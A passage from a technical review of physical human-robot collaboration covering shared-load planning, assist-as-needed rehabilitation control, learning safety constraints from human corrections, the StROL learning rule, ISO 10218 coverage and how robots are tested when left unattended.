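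The mug-carrying arm's weights, by contrast, do not change when nobody pushes. This simplified example shows what the robot gains and risks by treating inaction as evidence. Suppose the display gives 80% to a fork and 20% to a spoon, and the person can either do nothing or move the arm one unit towards the object they want. Moving the arm lowers the total cost by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for someone who wants the fork and by 0.8 for someone who wants the spoon. Under the usual model of noisy choice with β = 1, someone who wants the fork does nothing with probability 0.45, and someone who wants the spoon does nothing with probability 0.31. One step in which the person does nothing raises the robot's confidence in the fork from 80% to 85%, and seven such steps raise it above 99%.

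A robot that treats silence as agreement needs independent evidence that somebody is watching, such as a hand on the joystick. If the robot reaches for the fork while the person who wanted the spoon is away answering the door, it becomes almost certain that the person wants the fork because nobody is there to object.

### A table has two ends

A shared load is the clearest case for counting on the person's labour. If a robot and a person carry a 20-kilogram table, which weighs about 196 newtons, from opposite ends, each has to hold up about 98 newtons. Both know where the table is going, so the robot has nothing to learn about θ, but it still cannot do the job properly without the person.

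If the robot's planner sets the human force to zero, the robot has to support the whole table from one end. For a table 1.5 metres long, that means lifting 196 newtons while resisting a turning moment of about 147 newton metres. If the arm can't do this, no plan gets the table level and off the floor, so the robot has no reason to prefer lifting to standing still. If the arm is strong enough, the robot prepares to supply all the force, and the person's extra 98 newtons make the table jerk upwards unless the controller reacts quickly.

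Penalizing human effort cannot shift work to the robot. Statics requires the person to bear about half the load, so the penalty adds roughly the same amount to every plan that carries the table properly. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to leave the table where it is. The game-theoretic controller that Franceschi and colleagues studied can shift work between the two players, but there both players act on the same point and either can move it alone.

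Nikolaidis and colleagues use table-carrying to show how a shared load differs from a joystick. If the robot and the person pull in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move. A robot that wants to finish quickly therefore has to consider how stubborn its partner is, even without a separate penalty for disagreement. If the person will not adapt, the robot can finish only by going the person's way.

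The non-reliance rule is wrong for this task while the robot and the person are both holding the table. The person might still let go, but planning as if they were absent does not remove that risk. The robot has to plan on the person's force and also have a safe response if that force disappears, such as lowering its own end. Testing the robot alone would show little about how well it carries a table with someone. A more useful test would have the partner hesitate, turn the wrong way or let go halfway across the room.

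### Predicting how people respond to help

A robot that plans on human force has to predict it, which is difficult partly because people adjust their effort to the robot while the robot adjusts to them. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, model this as a limited number of steps of reasoning. They start with a human who ignores the robot, compute the robot's best response to that human, then the human's best response to that robot, and so on until they have five policies for the human and five for the robot.

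While working with the person, the robot compares the system's actual motion with the motion each of the five human policies would have produced. It updates the probability of each policy and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given the human input it predicts. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared this method with two simpler rules: using the stored response to the most probable human, and averaging all the stored responses. The task was to bring a system to rest, and both the system and the human were simulated.

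| Robot's rule | Robot effort | Human effort | Accumulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to predicted input | 25.79 | 67.56 | 112.42 |
| Stored response to likeliest human | 182.03 | 64.91 | 187.62 |
| Weighted average of stored responses | 122.04 | 62.47 | 155.05 |

The best response had the lowest total effort and the lowest cost, 40% and 27.5% below the other two rules. It also left the most work to the human, whose share of the weighted effort was 72%, compared with 26% and 34% under the other rules. The human worked only 4% to 8% harder in absolute terms, so the share rose mostly because the robot did less.

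The cost function in this experiment penalized a given human input twice as much as the same robot input, yet the robot still reduced its own effort. At each step, the predicted human input depends on the current state, so the penalty for it is the same whatever the robot does. Human effort can influence the robot's choice only through its estimate of the cost of later states. Raising the penalty therefore might not protect the person from extra work, as with λ on the mug-carrying arm.

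A robot that expects help can come to require it, even if nobody intended that. The simulated human always supplied its force, so the robot was right to rely on that force. A tired person might supply less, and someone who had let go would supply none. All five of the robot's human policies describe people who are actively working on the task, so the robot would mistake someone who had let go for one of them. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate cannot identify behaviour outside the stored policies, and that they assume the person's goal is known and fixed.

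Another simulation used a two-joint arm with a person pushing on its end. There, the best response had a cost of 11.10, while both alternatives exceeded 200,000. A gap that large reflects how violently the stored policies drove the arm more than it reflects the value of predicting people. In both tasks, the comparison between rules used a single starting position.

### When the effort is the purpose

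A rehabilitation robot may hold a stroke patient's forearm while they practise reaching. The robot could make the movement perfectly by itself, but then the patient would get no practice. In *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance*, Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2018) note that too much assistance undermines the therapeutic effect, which is why many systems adjust their support to the user's errors, speed or strength.

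Engineers call this approach assist-as-needed control. A simple version sets the robot's force for the next attempt, a′, from its present force, a, and the remaining error, e:

a′ = f·a + g·e

Here g sets how strongly the robot responds to error, and f is a forgetting term between 0 and 1. If f is 0.9 and the patient makes no error, the robot's help shrinks by a tenth at each attempt. A force of 10 newtons falls to about 5.9 after five attempts and 3.5 after ten.

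The forgetting term matters most when the patient contributes nothing. Suppose a reach needs 10 newtons, every 2 newtons missing leaves the hand 1 centimetre short, and g is 0.5. With f = 1, the robot never forgets, so it adds force until the error disappears and ends up supplying all 10 newtons while the patient rests. With f = 0.9, it settles at about 7.1 newtons and the hand stops 1.4 centimetres short, so the patient can always improve the movement by trying harder. If the patient supplies 6 newtons, for example, the robot settles at 2.9 and the shortfall drops to 0.6 centimetres.

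Forgetting does not force a patient to try, and one who is content to stop short can still leave most of the work to the robot. The behaviour it guards against is plausible, since people in Hoegerman and colleagues' study eased off when they could see that the robot was likely to do what they wanted. Easing off is useful for someone eating dinner with an assistive arm but harmful in therapy. However, the people in the study were steering with a joystick, not recovering from a stroke, so the results are weak evidence of how much a patient would ease off.

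Kalinowska and colleagues tried a different way to keep the user working. Twenty-eight healthy volunteers each had one arm strapped to a robot and used it to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. During training, a filter made the robot cancel pushes that would not help, but the robot never supplied the right push. Each volunteer made three sets of 30 attempts. Eighteen had the filter during the second set, ten never had it, and nobody had it in the third.

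In that last set, the people who had trained with the filter made smaller errors, balanced for longer and succeeded sooner than the others. The researchers had removed the robot's help to see what the person had learned, just as a test of autonomous performance removes the person's help to see what the robot has learned. The filter intervened only slightly less with more skilled people (the correlation was between −0.14 and −0.20, depending on how much of the first set counted towards skill), so a robot's rate of intervention would be a poor guide to when a patient is ready to work alone.

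In therapy, the patient needs to exert effort, so penalizing that effort works against the goal. With −λ‖u_h‖² in its reward, a planner that can choose how to divide the 10 newtons will supply as many as it can and leave the patient idle. Changing the minus to a plus would reward effort without limit, so the robot could get more reward by resisting with 5 newtons and making the patient push with 15. A safer term would penalize the distance from a target effort that a therapist has chosen. With a target of 6 newtons, the robot would plan to supply the other 4 and would lose reward if the patient did less or more.

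## Keeping an arm safe when nobody is there to correct it

An arm that is safe to touch can still be unsafe to leave alone. Suppose the mug-carrying arm plans a path that takes hot coffee over the edge of a laptop. It runs under impedance control with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, so its owner can hold it 10 centimetres off its path, clear of the laptop, by pushing with only about 10 newtons. It would also give way if it bumped into her. But when she lets go, it swings back over the laptop. Song, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe this return to the planned path as typical of compliant robots.

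While a person is there to correct the arm, the laptop stays dry on every run, so a record of those runs would show no accidents. Once the person leaves, the arm's softness doesn't protect the laptop, because the arm can spill coffee without pressing hard on anything. A stiff arm with a perfect plan would never go near the laptop, but it could injure somebody who stepped into its path.

### A limit instead of a weight

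The arm could learn from her push to put a negative weight on being above the laptop, but other features can outweigh it. If passing over the laptop loses 2 points and going around it loses 3, the arm carries the coffee over the laptop. A constraint rules out every path over the laptop, however long the detour, and the arm has to stop if there is no other path.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, describe a robot that learns such a constraint from corrections. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. A plan ξ is allowed if

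g_θ(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ) ≤ 0

The features φ describe the plan, but the unknown weights θ now set a boundary instead of a reward. The designer supplies the cost of the task, J, and the robot minimizes

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ))

The second term rises without limit as the plan approaches the boundary, which keeps the robot inside it. A larger γ makes the robot more cautious.

### What one correction rules out

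The robot uses the direction of a correction and ignores its strength. It assumes that a small move in that direction would lower B under the person's own constraint, and that the plan has not yet crossed the boundary the person has in mind. It keeps a candidate θ only if

⟨a, ∇B(ξ, θ)⟩ ≤ 0 and g_θ(ξ) < 0

where a is the correction and ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest.

Suppose the arm carries the coffee alongside the laptop. To use invented numbers, each centimetre further away adds 1 to the task cost, γ is 5, and −g is the margin m between the arm and the boundary, in centimetres. Moving a centimetre away also lowers the second term by about 5/m. The two effects balance when m is 5, so the arm settles where it estimates the margin to be 5 centimetres.

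Its owner then pushes it further from the laptop. If her boundary were 8 centimetres from the arm, that move would raise the task cost by 1 and lower the other term by only about 0.6. The robot therefore discards that boundary and every other boundary more than 5 centimetres away, as well as any that the arm would already have crossed. A push twice as hard would give the same result, unlike under the 2017 rule.

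Both assumptions can fail. If the owner pushes the wrong way by mistake, the robot may discard the right boundary, and no later push can bring it back. Under the 2017 rule, one push can reverse another. If she waits to push until the arm is already closer than she wants, the robot also discards the right boundary, because the arm has crossed it. Xie and colleagues provide an emergency stop for such cases, but the 2026 timing data discussed earlier suggest that people often correct a robot very late.

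### How many corrections are enough

The robot's next θ is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of remaining candidates. Each correction cuts the set through the θ in use, as in the example, where the cut fell at exactly 5 centimetres. Choosing a central θ therefore prevents a correction from removing only a tiny part of the set. With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the volume.

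Suppose the starting set has volume V₀ and contains a ball of acceptable weights with radius ρ. If every correction fits the assumptions, the robot will find acceptable weights within

K = ⌈ln(τ_r ρ^r / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)⌉

corrections, where τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. After K corrections, the remaining set would be smaller than the ball, but a valid correction never removes any of the ball, so the search must have ended by then.

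Xie and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights. The starting set was a square with sides of 8, and ρ was 0.02. Each correction at least halves the area, so the formula gives a limit of 16 corrections. The paper gives 17.28, apparently because the calculation leaves out π. Over 50 runs, the method needed 11.76 corrections on average, compared with 240.38 for a method that also used the strength of each correction. A simulated two-link arm with five unknown weights needed 25 to 30 corrections, while the formula gives a limit of 69. A program with access to the true constraint generated all of these corrections.

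The limit grows quickly with the number of weights. The researchers tested the method on people with a drone game that had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. With that many weights, each correction is guaranteed to remove only about 5% of the volume, so 28% could remain after 25 valid corrections. Even if every θ in the largest ball that fits in the starting set were acceptable, the formula would give a limit of 342 corrections. Players failed if they needed more than 25, so the guarantee cannot explain why some succeeded.

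The robot can also detect that its model does not fit. If the acceptable weights lie outside the starting set, the remaining candidates shrink towards its edge, and the robot declares a failure if its final estimate is close enough to that edge. When the starting square was too small, the pendulum stopped after seven corrections. But the proof assumes that acceptable weights exist somewhere, so it does not cover an arm with no feature for the laptop, where no weights would be acceptable. The robot also checks this only after K − 1 corrections, which is far more than anyone would give a robot with 20 weights.

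### A gate, a slot and a watering pot

Fifteen people from Arizona State University used a keyboard to correct a simulated drone as it flew towards a narrow gate in an unknown position. They also guided the gripper of a simulated Franka arm through a slot. Each person taught each robot ten times. A drone trial counted as a success if the drone then reached its targets six times in a row without hitting the gate. People succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both tasks. Successful trials took an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm.

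The same people taught a real Franka arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. When somebody touched the arm, its joints went slack, and the robot inferred the direction of the correction from how its hand had moved. It then used that direction to update the constraint it would follow after the contact. The researchers kept the nozzle of the watering pot sealed until the person was satisfied, then unsealed it and measured the water. The arm poured more than 50 grams, which counted as success, in 84.0% of trials. Successful trials took 6.88 corrections on average. This measure does not show how much water missed the sink.

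The boundary the drone learned depended heavily on where people had corrected it. Its three targets were all higher than the gate, so it kept flying too high and people kept bringing it down. The average learned boundary matched the top edge of the gate but not the bottom edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate, and they suggest teaching with more varied targets. Song and colleagues (2025) criticize the method for this dependence on the task and for needing frequent corrections. Seven pushes seem reasonable for learning to pour, but needing another seven for every new target would be a burden.

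Mistaken corrections were the main cause of failure in the user studies. Xie and colleagues suggest making the cuts less strict or filtering out doubtful corrections, but they have not tested either.

### A learning rule that allows for mistakes

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) changes the learning rule in advance so that mistakes do less harm. Its robot learns reward weights rather than a constraint. If someone pushes such a robot too far from a pitcher of water, it may learn to avoid the pitcher too strongly. If the person then pushes it back too far, the estimate can swing back and forth without settling.

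Like the 2017 rule, theirs adds αg to θ after a push, where α is the learning rate and g depends on the push. If the person wants θ* and the error is e = θ* − θ, the update brings the estimate closer when

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

This is the condition for the squared error to fall. StROL replaces g with g̃ = g + ĝ, where ĝ is a correction term computed by a neural network. The network trains before anyone touches the robot, using simulated people with likely objectives and noisy pushes. With g̃ in place of g, training makes the left-hand side as negative as possible across these examples.

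For example, suppose θ = 0, α = 1 and θ* = −1, so the person wants the arm to avoid the laptop. A push that is too hard gives g = −2.5. The left-hand side is then 6.25 − 5 = 1.25, and the error grows from 1 to 1.5. If the network has learned that people usually want either −1 or +1, it can add 1.5 to bring the estimate to −1.

Mehta and colleagues do not let ĝ exceed g in size, so ĝ can cancel a push in the wrong direction but not reverse it. Without this limit, ĝ could pull every estimate towards the objectives used in training and prevent people from teaching anything else.

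Twelve people taught a real Franka arm three ways of carrying a cup near a plate and a pitcher. They used StROL, the rule that adjusts one weight at a time, and the rule by Bobu and colleagues that discounts pushes inconsistent with the robot's model. With StROL, people spent less time correcting the arm (F(2,22) = 5.602, p < 0.05), and the path it learned had lower regret (F(1.33,14.65) = 9.108, p < 0.05). With the older rules, some people corrected the arm for a long time without reducing regret, and others gave up after a few attempts.

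Regret in this study describes the path the robot would plan from its learned weights, so it includes no human force. But it covers only the task the person had just taught, and the robot started afresh each time. StROL had trained on the objectives of two of the three tasks. The reported tests combine all three, so they don't show whether its advantage held on the third, which was new to it.

The simulations give some reason for doubt. StROL did no better than the older rules when 100 simulated people had objectives it had not trained for, but it kept its advantage with that robot arm when people were noisier than expected. In a highway simulation, where misjudging another driver could cause a crash, its error was no longer significantly lower than most other methods' error once drivers became much noisier and more biased.

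### What the industrial standard covers

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the workpieces and the task program. Both parts have a clause on hand-guided control. In Part 1, ISO (2025) lists hand-guided control as one of the capabilities for collaborative applications, along with monitoring the distance to people and limiting power and force. Other clauses address emergency stops, speed limits and monitored standstills, and an annex to Part 2 covers limits for contact.

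The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes hand-guided control as having two separate stages. A worker controls the robot's motion for part of a task, and the robot then performs an automated task once the worker presses a hold-to-run button. In this description, guiding the robot doesn't change what it does later.

Neither part of the standard has a clause on learning from guidance. In Part 2, ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" and explains that only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that changes its path after every push may therefore no longer match the validated application. Limits on speed and force can still protect people from the arm after it has learned something wrong, but they won't stop it from carrying coffee too close to a laptop.

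Part 2 would not cover a mug-carrying arm in somebody's home, because ISO excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access. Part 2 also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids, although Xie and colleagues mention corrosive liquids as a reason for teaching an arm to pour safely.

### Evidence from robots left alone

Several studies of learning from corrections or hand guidance measure what the robot would do without a person, but some tests resemble the teaching more closely than others.

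| Study | Human input before the test | Test without a person | Situations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, drone game | 15.7 corrections on average | Six successful simulated flights in a row | Same three targets, varied starting positions |
| Xie and colleagues, real arm | 6.88 corrections on average | Water poured by the real arm | Same start and target |
| Mehta and colleagues | Correction time, not number | Calculated path | Same task |
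| Bobu and colleagues, taught features | Ten hand-guided traces | Calculated paths | 100 random pairs of starts and goals |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 correction runs | 20 attempts by the real arm | Same task |

The two studies with real arms tested the arms on the tasks that people had just taught. The only test with many new starts and goals used calculated paths and scored them by reward, so it did not count how often an arm would have hit something.

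The number of runs is also small for a claim about safety. A drone that hits the gate on one flight in ten has a 53% chance of completing six flights without a collision, and people could keep teaching it until it managed six. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a hundred runs, researchers would need about 300 consecutive runs without a failure.

The test of the simulated car trained with HACO was closer to the kind of test an unattended arm needs, because it used new road scenes and counted safety violations as well as arrivals.
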